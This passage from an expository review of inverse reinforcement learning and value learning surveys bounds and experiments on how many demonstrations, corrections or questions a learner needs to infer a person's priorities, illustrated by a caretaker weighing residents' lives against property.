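Amin and colleagues also prove that some sequences of tasks force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). In their proof, an adversary asks about one feature at a time and always sets the stakes at the middle of the range the learner still considers possible. The learner can then only guess, and is wrong half the time. For ten features and ε = 0.01, this argument gives roughly 33 mistakes.

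Much of the gap between 33 and 1,570 comes from redrawing the ellipsoid. A cut through the centre removes half the volume, but with ten features the new ellipsoid may be only 4.4% smaller. The learner could instead keep the exact shape that remains and act on its centre of gravity. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any plane through the centre of gravity of a convex shape leaves at least 37% of the volume on each side. The same volume argument gives a limit of about 130 mistakes, although the exact centre of gravity is much harder to compute when there are many features.

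### Why few mistakes may leave the ordering unknown

A learner that has stopped making mistakes may still not know how the person ranks their priorities. Amin and colleagues point out that if the same task comes up every time, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, whatever weights the person gives their priorities. In the building where every precaution saves £200,000 of property per life, a learner that put property first could go for years without a correction.

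The learner's weights are provably within ε of the true ones if no possible task could cause another mistake. A learner that takes tasks as they come can't ensure this. Letting it choose the tasks' rewards in a fixed environment helps only if the available policies differ from each other in every direction. They don't in the building with £200,000 of property per life, so no bonus for saving lives or property would show how the caretaker weighs one against the other.

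The limit of 1,570 also assumes that each correction reveals the average results of the person's whole policy. A person would more likely step in after a bad action and show a single course of action from that point. Chance affects the outcome of each demonstration, so the learner needs a batch of corrections before it can safely make a cut. With ten states, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, Amin and colleagues' formula gives batches of about 3,500 corrections, and the total can reach millions.

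### When one mistake costs a life

A limit on the number of mistakes doesn't help much if the first mistake leaves a resident to die. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all guarantees for learners of this kind assume that no single mistake is too harmful. They study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the probability that the learner never causes one. The learner tries to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

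In general, a learner cannot reliably avoid catastrophe if it rarely asks its mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many small groups, each with its own safe action, so that asking about one group reveals nothing about the others. The learner then has to guess in most groups, and over a long enough time it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

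They show that it becomes possible under two main assumptions. The mentor must follow a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. And if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The learner then mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's rule. It asks the mentor at random from time to time, and it always asks when the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action the learner is considering.

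The learner may still have to ask very often. Over T steps, the proven upper bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million steps is 100,000 questions if n is 1 and 720,000 if n is 10. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments that the learner's actions can change permanently, and the number of questions still grows more slowly than the number of steps.

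The search for the value of a life shows what a learner gains and loses by asking before it acts. Suppose the learner can't choose the stakes, which start at £2 of property per life and double each time. A learner that asks about every conflict it can't yet settle will ask 20 questions, the last at £1.05 million, when the caretaker first prefers the property. A learner that acts on the logarithmic midpoint of its range, and learns only from corrections, will make only two mistakes, but in the first it will let someone die to save £32,768 of property.

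### Choosing the environment

Two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify a reward, but designers may have hundreds available and not know which to use. Villin and colleagues give an algorithm in which the learner repeatedly picks one environment from a fixed set, such as simulated buildings with different layouts, and watches the person act there.

The learner first goes through the environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the weights. It then calculates how much the person's behaviour in each environment would change if the weights changed, and picks the environment where the person's behaviour is most sensitive to the changes in the weights that the data so far can't rule out. If it had watched the caretaker only in buildings with £200,000 of property per life, it would therefore choose the warehouse with £1 million per life.

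Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the shortfall in the worst environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent weights the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments, though a larger set makes the first phase longer. If the learner moves to an environment outside the set, some error may remain however much data it has, because the right behaviour there may depend on weights that no environment in the set reveals.

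An experiment tested this on 100 small mazes with the same three goals of unknown value. A learner that chose its mazes from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The guarantee doesn't cover the learner that chose from the start, which skips the algorithm's first phase. The full algorithm spent a third of its budget on that phase and caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

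Choosing helps most when some environments are much more revealing than others. In another test, the learners saw 100 demonstrations in ten environments and then faced 1,000 new environments. When the original ten differed from each other by uneven amounts, the worst shortfall was 0.126 for the learner that chose from the start and 0.196 for the one that took them in turn. When all ten were about equally different from each other, the figures were 0.029 and 0.032.

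The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated person wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the reachable squares were equally good. The simulated people followed the assumed formula exactly, but a human in such a maze might behave quite differently. The tests also covered only small environments whose features the learner already knew.

### Choosing the situation

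Other methods keep the environment fixed and choose the situation in which the person acts next. Always choosing the situation where the person's action is hardest to predict can stop a learner from learning anything, as Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) show in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One corner of their simulated grid is a jail that no action can leave. All actions there are equally good, so the person chooses at random, and the learner keeps asking about the jail forever. Similarly, it could keep asking a caretaker which of two stairwells comes first when the caretaker has no preference.

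Bajgar and colleagues' learner instead requests demonstrations where it expects to learn most about whether its policy is wrong. The researchers prove the first upper limit on how many demonstrations active IRL needs when the person makes errors. Until the learner is confident enough in its policy, there must be some situation where it has a real chance of being seriously wrong. Watching the person there provides, on average, at least some minimum amount of information. The limit is the learner's initial uncertainty divided by this minimum.

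This limit is far too high to be useful in practice. For ten states and two actions, with β = 4, γ = 0.9, an allowed error of 0.1 and 90% confidence, it is about 23 million demonstrations. In a simulated grid with 100 states, a version of the method that focused on the states its policy would visit most often reached the same error and confidence after about 50 demonstrations.

That version also outperformed a learner that chose the questions that would reveal most about the reward. A learner that only has to act in the caretaker's building can stop asking about the value of a life once it has established that the value is above £400,000, but it would need to ask more questions to estimate the exchange rate itself.

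*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Brown, Cui and Niekum, describes a learner that chooses its questions based on how much a wrong policy could lose. The learner samples many possible reward functions from its current beliefs and calculates how much its policy would lose under each one from each starting situation. It asks about the situation where the 95th percentile of this loss is highest, and stops asking once that figure falls below a limit the designers set.

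If such a learner planned to go upstairs in a fire but saw a 10% chance that the caretaker put property first, it would ask about fires long before stairwells. But if that chance fell to 4% and going upstairs was right in all other cases, the 95th percentile of the loss would be zero, and the learner would stop asking about fires, however bad the remaining mistake might be. Designers who worry about unlikely disasters would have to use a much higher percentile.

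In one of Brown, Cui and Niekum's simulated grids, a learner that asked random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss below 0.01 as one that chose its questions. Choosing helped much less in grids where almost every situation was informative. In the simulated comparisons in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), the best method needed 413 questions to predict 90% of preferences correctly, while random questioning needed 958. Noisier answers raised both numbers but increased the relative advantage of choosing questions.

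None of these tests made informative situations as rare as fires, so they probably understate how much choosing would save there.

A learner can also choose events that reveal a person's attitude to risk. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses Singh and colleagues' model of a driver who prepares for the worst within a range of probabilities. Each of the driver's choices rules out part of that range. The learner controls the car in front and favours manoeuvres that are likely to rule out parts it hasn't yet explored. In simulations of six random systems, this made learning faster and more consistent.

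The evidence from people is weaker. In Chen and colleagues' driving test, the car in front chose its manoeuvres at random, and the researchers checked afterwards which ones their method would have selected. They didn't compare random and selected manoeuvres in separate drives because participants tended to change their driving style between simulations. The method also assumes that the driver's expectations stay fixed, but a driver who sees the car in front brake more often may start to expect braking.

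### Learning from someone who knows the answer

A teacher who knows the answer can choose demonstrations better than any learner could. To teach an exchange rate of £1 million per life, the caretaker could save a person instead of £990,000 of property, and then save £1,010,000 of property instead of a person. Those two demonstrations narrow the rate to a range of about 2%. A learner searching between £1 and £1 billion would need 11 questions to do the same.

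*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Brown and Niekum, gives an algorithm for finding a small set of demonstrations that narrows down the weights as far as the person's whole policy would. Each demonstrated choice rules out the weights on one side of a plane. Only some of these planes form the boundary of the weights that fit the whole policy, so the demonstrations need to supply only those. The algorithm repeatedly picks the demonstration that adds the most boundary planes still missing. This doesn't always produce the smallest set, but it comes reasonably close.

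In 20 random grids with 81 squares and eight features, the algorithm chose an average of about 17 situation-action pairs. A learner shown these pairs picked the wrong action in 0.7% of squares. An earlier method was designed to shrink the volume of possible weights as fast as possible, but it stopped after five to eight pairs, and its learner picked the wrong action in 19–31% of squares.

Brown and Niekum also used their algorithm to estimate the best an active learner could do. In 100 random grids, the risk-aware method came close to that estimate. Asking where the action was hardest to predict ended up no better than asking at random.

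Even a perfect teacher of this kind can convey no more than the person's whole policy would, so it can't settle an ordering that the policy leaves open. The algorithm also assumes that the teacher makes no errors and someone can give it the correct reward in advance. Many people probably couldn't state their exchange rate between lives and property.

A learner can infer more from each demonstration if the demonstrations are chosen to teach it and it takes this into account. If the caretaker chooses to demonstrate a rescue that costs £990,000 of property, the learner can infer that this is probably close to the most the caretaker would give up. In Brown and Niekum's simulated task of sorting balls into bins, a learner that makes this kind of inference needed fewer demonstrations than a standard one. But the same inference would mislead a learner observing a real fire, where the archive might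 just happen to be worth £990,000.

### Choosing which priorities to compare

A learner that ranks many items can ask fewer questions if it knows how the items are related. In Jamieson and Nowak's model, each item is a point in a space, and a person prefers items closer to their ideal point. For example, 100 safety measures might be placed in two dimensions, according to how much each one protects people and how much it protects property. Only about 12 million orderings are then possible, so the learner needs at least 24 error-free comparisons in the worst case. If every ordering were possible, it would need at least 525.

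The algorithm adds items to the ranking one at a time, in random order. Before it compares a new item with an old one, it checks whether earlier answers already determine the result. As the list grows, earlier answers determine more comparisons, so later items need fewer questions. The total number of questions grows, on average, in proportion to d log n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of items. In simulations with 100 items, the algorithm never used more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions.

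Choosing comparisons doesn't always help this much. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) compared a different adaptive method with simply counting how often each item won, using between 8 and 256 comparisons. The two were almost equally accurate, but the adaptive method was too conservative and left many pairs unresolved. It was also slower because it had to wait for each answer before choosing the next question.

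### Questions with noisy answers

If the person sometimes answers wrongly, the learner can repeat each question and accept the majority answer. In Jamieson and Nowak's formula, the number of repeats is proportional to 1/(1 − 2p)², where p is the fraction of answers that are wrong. To rank 100 items correctly with 95% confidence, the formula gives 32 repeats per question if p is 0.1, and 128 if p is 0.3. The number of repeats also grows with log n, so the total number of answers grows in proportion to d log² n instead of d log n.

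To handle mistakes that a person makes every time, Jamieson and Nowak's learner decides whether A ranks above B by comparing both with many items that probably lie between them and taking the majority result. This can't settle the order of neighbours, because nothing lies between them. In a test on people's judgements of how similar 100 sounds were, using two dimensions, the method queried about 14.5% of the pairs. The resulting rankings disagreed with people's judgements on 31% of pairs, compared with 23% for rankings based on all the data.

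The five-question search for the value of a life is unreliable if each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. All five answers are then correct only 59% of the time, and an error in the first puts the value far off. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of a correct result to 96%, but requires 25 questions.

The search does better if the caretaker is noisily rational, with β = 0.01 as before. The first four questions are easy because their stakes are far from £1 million, and only the last is close enough to make an error likely. The search finds the right range about 87% of the time with five questions. When it fails, it usually ends up in the range just below, from £422,000 to £806,000.

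## Assumptions about people that reduce the count or mislead the learner

Starting a learner at even odds leaves out anything its designers already know about people. Suppose nine caretakers in ten put lives first, and the error share e is 0.1. For one of these nine, a learner that starts at 9 to 1 in favour of lives needs 2.5 conflicts on average to reach odds of 99 to 1 on the caretaker's true priority, compared with 3.7 from even odds. For the tenth caretaker, who puts property first, it needs 4.9. Across all ten, it needs an average of one fewer conflict per caretaker, or 1,000 fewer observations if one in 1,000 is a conflict.

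If 99 caretakers in 100 put lives first, the learner can start with odds of 99 to 1 that any given caretaker does, and stop without observing anyone. It will then be wrong about every caretaker who puts property first.

### Pooling people with similar priorities

Designers can estimate starting odds by watching many people. If 1,000 buildings each have a conflict once in 1,000 days, a learner that pools their records sees about one conflict a day. But it learns about caretakers in general, and a particular caretaker may be different.

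Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that each person's feature weights are a common set of weights plus random noise. Each person does what is best by their own weights. The learner sees one stretch of behaviour from each person and tries to find a policy that does well by the common weights. Noothigattu and colleagues defend the assumption by citing John Rawls's comparison of morality with grammar. Speakers of a language share its rules but make mistakes, and people may share moral rules in the same way.

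They prove that

n = 72d ln(2/δ)/(ε²(1 − γ)²)

people are enough for d features. With ten features, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, that is about 27 million people, each watched for 66 steps. Allowing ten times the error reduces it to about 266,000. These numbers are large, but Noothigattu and colleagues point out that an earlier system for ethical dilemmas used data from 1.3 million people.

The guarantee is only that the learner does about as well as if it picked one of the people at random and copied them. Some of those people act badly by the weights they all share because their choices are noisy, so the learner can fall short of the best policy no matter how many people it watches.

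Noothigattu and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case. Suppose caretakers can choose between three plans for a fire. Plan A protects lives and property moderately well, plan B fully protects property but slightly endangers lives, and plan C does the reverse. If the common weights are equal, A is the best plan. But noise tilts many people towards B or C, and if the danger is the right size, each plan is best for exactly a third of them. The researchers then add two more features and construct different common weights that make B the best plan but still split people into equal thirds, so even data from infinitely many people could not show whether A or B was better. The researchers expect copying to work well in typical cases, which are less finely balanced.

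A bigger risk is that people's priorities differ by more than noise can explain. If half of all caretakers value a life at £10 million and half at £100,000, the average is about £5 million, which is not what either group believes.

### Shared meanings and separate weights

People may agree on what a value means while disagreeing about how much it matters. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that handles the two separately. It first uses comparisons to learn a reward for each value, and the whole society shares these rewards. It then watches each person to find the weights they put on those values. In theory, the first step needs only comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen histories, if a value is a weighted sum of p features and people can state exactly how much better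 one history is than another.

In practice the researchers used many more, giving the learner 10,000 comparisons for each value. In their simulated fire, firefighters weighed professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving lives no matter what). The learner then recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within about 0.002 and predicted over 99% of their preferences between random pairs of histories. However, it received each firefighter's complete policy instead of a sample of behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how many demonstrations such a learner would need.

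A second simulation, on part of Shanghai's road network, had the same problem as the building with £200,000 of property per life. Drivers cared about fuel, comfort and travel time, but the roads that saved fuel usually saved time too. One driver put weights of 0.67 on time, 0.33 on comfort and 0 on fuel. The learner inferred 0.45, 0.41 and 0.15, and still predicted the driver's routes perfectly. It ranked the weights correctly wherever they differed, but the routes alone did not guarantee this.

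Pooling can also work when a society contains several groups. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method for one-off choices from *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025). The learner assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers, adjusts the weights and the shared meanings to fit those answers better, and then repeats both steps. It also collects people's answers about behaviour that its current policies produce, because a reward that fits old comparisons may fail on new behaviour.

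One experiment used 15 simulated firefighters, three for each of five sets of weights. Each gave about 100 overall preferences and 100 judgements for each value, then answered further questions. The learner usually found four groups and sometimes five, and predicted 96.8% of preferences in a separate test. A version without the further questions predicted 91.5%. In a driving task, 28 simulated drivers held 14 different sets of weights. The learner sorted them into only four to six groups and predicted 90.8% of preferences.

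Once a learner knows the groups, placing a new person in one of them takes little data. Three error-free answers can distinguish up to eight groups, whereas finding the value of a life to within 1% took 12 chosen questions. But the method is more likely to separate groups that disagree often. If a few caretakers differed from the rest only in fires, the learner could merge them with a larger group and lose very little accuracy.

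### Inferring one value from another

Most of what people care about never shows in their behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), de Font-Reaulx gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. Few people have to act on this preference, but others can predict it because they know people value their health. De Font-Reaulx argues that many values are connected in this way, with people wanting one thing because they expect it to bring about another.

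The proposal is to write the value of an outcome as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is how much the person values the outcome for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much the outcome changes the expected value of some other thing, x, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose the caretaker values a life at £1 million and believes that a new fire door would prevent 0.001 deaths. If the caretaker doesn't care about doors for their own sake, the learner can infer that the door is worth £1,000 to them, even if they have never bought one.

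Assuming that people value some things only as means to others could save many observations. Thousands of things in a building matter only because they affect residents or property, so one exchange rate between lives and property would cover them all. The learner can't get that rate from this assumption, though, because most people don't value either one as a means to the other.

The idea also works less well in reverse, from a choice to the value behind it. If the caretaker pays £1,000 for the door, the learner can infer a value of £1 million per life only if it knows what the caretaker expects the door to do and can rule out other reasons for buying it. De Font-Reaulx does not test the idea in an experiment, and leaves open what a system should do when a value rests on a false belief, such as the belief that smoking is harmless.

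The number of observations would also fall if a few underlying traits determined all of a person's values. Nine exchange rates are enough to compare ten priorities, and finding them takes 45 questions, at five error-free questions each. If two traits determined all nine rates, and the learner knew how, about ten questions could be enough. This would help explain how people can guess the values of someone they have just met.

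But the learner would first have to discover the traits, probably from data on many people. Traits that explain most choices might not explain those made in the rare conflicts between lives and property.

### Fires in a building the caretaker thinks is empty

Suppose that in 60% of fires the caretaker wrongly believes the resident is out, and saves a valuable painting instead. In the other 40%, the caretaker knows the resident is home and tries to rescue them 90% of the time. The record then shows the caretaker saving the painting in 64% of fires and going to the resident in 36%, even though the caretaker puts lives first.

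A learner that assumes the caretaker knows who is at home treats every fire as a conflict between lives and property. With e = 0.1, it divides the odds that lives come first by nine whenever the caretaker saves the painting. After 25 typical fires, in which the caretaker goes to the painting 16 times and to the resident nine times, it puts the odds that property comes first at 4.8 million to 1. As fires accumulate, the learner grows more confident, while the chance that the record favours the right ordering falls from 36% after one fire to 17% after 11 and about 0.2% after 101.

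If the learner knew how often the caretaker made this mistake, it could learn the right ordering from the same fires. A trip to the painting would have a probability of 0.64 if lives came first and 0.96 if property did, so it would reduce the odds that lives came first by only a third. A trip to the resident would multiply those odds by nine. From even odds, the learner would need about nine fires to reach 99 to 1.

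Learning how often the caretaker is mistaken requires evidence about what the caretaker believes. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who picks up a can of anchovies. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If Ben is known to hate anchovies, a mistake becomes more likely. Designers could collect such evidence by asking the caretaker, without warning, who is at home. If the caretaker wrongly believed 60% of the time that the resident was out, five of these checks would have a 99% chance of catching at least one such mistake.

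Without such evidence, the record of fires fits a second caretaker equally well, one who puts property first but does the opposite by mistake in 36% of fires. If the learner has to infer both the ordering and how often the caretaker errs, it can't distinguish the two caretakers however many fires it sees.

### Opposite goals that produce the same behaviour

This is a mild case of a more general problem. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. If the learner knows nothing about the planner, it can match any reward function to any behaviour by choosing a suitable planner.

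In the clearest example, one person perfectly maximises a reward and another perfectly minimises its negative. Whatever scores highest under the reward scores lowest under its negative, so both people always do the same thing. The table lists four explanations for why a caretaker always goes upstairs to rescue the resident.

| What the caretaker wants | How the caretaker chooses |
|---|---|
| Residents to live | Picks the best action by that standard |
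| Residents to die | Picks the worst action by that standard |
| Nothing | Goes upstairs whatever the rewards are |
| To perform whichever action they in fact perform | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |

When the learner knows how people choose, watching them in a second building can often settle what they want. Without that knowledge, a second building doesn't help, because someone maximising a reward behaves the same in every building as someone minimising its negative. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a proof that, whatever a learner does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest possible loss, and observation alone can't rule that reward out.

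When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. To turn a maximiser of a reward into a minimiser of its negative, a programmer only has to add two minus signs, so the two programs have almost the same length. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. If the programs differed by ten bits, the prior would favour the shorter one by about 1,000 to 1, but nothing in the proof shows that the shorter one would be correct.

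Simplicity may also favour explanations in which the caretaker wants nothing. Any complete explanation must reproduce the caretaker's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The explanation that the caretaker wants nothing adds hardly anything to this description, but a realistic explanation has to add how strong each bias is. For example, one experiment found that irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and that the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the realistic explanation is 20 bits longer, it starts at odds of about a million to 1 against, and no observation will change those odds.

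Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the simple but absurd explanations exist, but they only argue that the realistic one is longer, citing how much people disagree, across and within cultures, about what counts as rational. The proofs also assume a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right explanation was the shortest.

### Assumptions that rule out the opposites

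People judge what others want every day, and their judgements often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, and suggest that designers build some of these into the learner. Even a few might help a lot. For example, the learner could assume that a caretaker who jumps clear of a falling beam is trying not to get hurt. If it also assumes that the same planner is at work in every choice, it can rule out the possibility that the caretaker always does the worst thing by their own standards, but not that they choose well on ordinary days and badly in fires.

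Another approach is to infer people's biases together with their goals. Some researchers have done this for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases in general from demonstrations on many similar tasks. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that Shah's group concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge.

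A person's bias can help a learner that already knows about it. Suppose an alarm test takes £100 worth of effort and, as before, saves 0.002 lives and £400 of property over the coming years. The test is worth £2,400 to a caretaker who values a life at £1 million and £600 to one who values it at £100,000, so both will do it. But if both are short-sighted and count only a tenth of the benefits, the test is worth £240 to the first and £60 to the second, and only the first will do it. The bias makes a routine choice depend on how much the caretaker values a life, so a learner that knows about the short-sightedness can distinguish the two caretakers in a single day.

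Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations. They took the formula for a rational person's choices and changed one part at a time to produce biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. In 20 small random environments, the learner knew the type and strength of the person's bias and had to choose between 64 possible rewards. For every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses, at least one strength of the bias made 30 steps of behaviour more informative than 30 steps from a perfectly rational person. Other strengths, especially extreme ones, made learning harder.

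They also proved that in some cases rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while biased behaviour reveals as much as any behaviour could. Noisily rational behaviour can also be far more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, as when the caretaker's errors revealed an exact exchange rate.

The same bias misleads a learner that models it wrongly. If the short-sighted caretaker who values a life at £100,000 skips the alarm test, a learner that assumes perfect foresight will conclude that the test is worth less than £100 to them. The property alone is worth £400, so the learner would infer that the caretaker values a life at minus £150,000 or less. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the starting probabilities. A learner that knew the type of bias, but only roughly its strength,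 still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. All these people were simulated, because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check the answer.

### How small an error in the model can matter

No model of people will be exactly right, and in the worst case even a small error in the model can make the inferred reward very wrong. Hong and colleagues show this for people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but for whom the squared error of the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value.

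The trick is to change the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. If a demonstration shows the wheel turned by 12.3 degrees, the person is unusually likely to turn it by exactly that amount, and not by 12.2 or 12.4. Hong and colleagues consider this kind of person unlikely to exist, and identify a condition under which small errors do little harm. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount, c, as the reward's parameters change. Under this condition the average squared error in those parameters is at most

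(2/c) × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true behaviour and the model, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the squared error. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them would not lower the limit.

In tests by Hong and colleagues, small errors in the model of human behavior did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. The tests used simulated grids and a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, with both simulated biases and demonstrations from people.

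The theorem doesn't quite cover the caretaker, because its condition has to hold in every situation. On most mornings the caretaker would do the same thing whichever way they ranked lives and property, so the probabilities don't curve at all as the ranking changes. One could instead average the curvature over all situations, but then c would shrink with the conflict rate and the limit on the error would rise.

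### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

Designers may know roughly how good each demonstrator is without knowing what mistakes that person makes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) show how to use this knowledge when a learner watches one demonstrator who always acts optimally and others whose results fall short by no more than a known amount.

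Suppose an experienced caretaker gives up the £200,000 archive for an even chance of saving the resident. A life must then be worth at least £400,000. A trainee with the same priorities goes to the basement instead, and the designers know that the trainee's choices never lose more than £100,000 of value. The trip upstairs is therefore worth at most £300,000, and a life at most £600,000. The learner could not get this upper limit from watching the experienced caretaker in any number of fires of the same kind, or from a trainee who always made the same choices as the experienced caretaker.

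Adding imperfect demonstrators can leave fewer feasible rewards to choose between, but it can also increase the number of observations the learner needs to identify them. Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the feasible reward set takes at least as many samples with the extra demonstrators as without them, and sometimes many more. The number grows as the weaker demonstrators' actions become rarer, because the learner has to estimate how often they take them.

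Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the assumption that any demonstrator acts optimally. Their learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's shortfall from optimal behaviour stays within a stated limit, so adding a demonstrator can never make the set larger. They prove that this set can come close to the set of rewards that make the best behaviour optimal, even if every demonstrator is poor, provided that the demonstrators' mistakes differ enough.

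In the main experiment, demonstrators had to reach one corner of a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. They used the portals they knew about and ignored the rest, and each gave 100 demonstrations. The comparison method used maximum entropy, which is based on noisily rational choice, and treated all demonstrators as equally reliable. The table shows how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the learned reward, so zero is ideal.

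| What the demonstrators knew | Method | Shortfall with 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal than the previous demonstrator | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One more portal than the previous demonstrator | Limits on shortfall | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One portal each, all different | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| One portal each, all different | Limits on shortfall | 0.389 | 0.043 |

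When each of the 20 demonstrators knew about a different portal, 20 times as much data barely helped the maximum entropy method. At any given portal, 19 of the demonstrators behaved as if it wasn't there, and the method treated their ignorance as a preference. Twenty caretakers who each knew who was at home on only one floor would create the same problem.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a small language model that learned to judge answers to arithmetic tasks. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one of the five tools correctly. The maximum entropy method ranked the best answer above a slightly worse one only 32% of the time on average, below the 50% it would have scored by treating all answers as equal. With limits on shortfall, the score rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five.

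The limits are also an assumption about people. When designers don't know them, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the learner's performance. This is risky when conflicts are rare, because performance on ordinary days may not reveal that a limit is too tight. If both the experienced caretaker and the trainee value a life at £1 million, the trainee's trip to the basement loses £300,000 of value, which exceeds the assumed limit of £100,000. The range from £400,000 to £600,000 then excludes the true value, and further demonstrations can only narrow the range.
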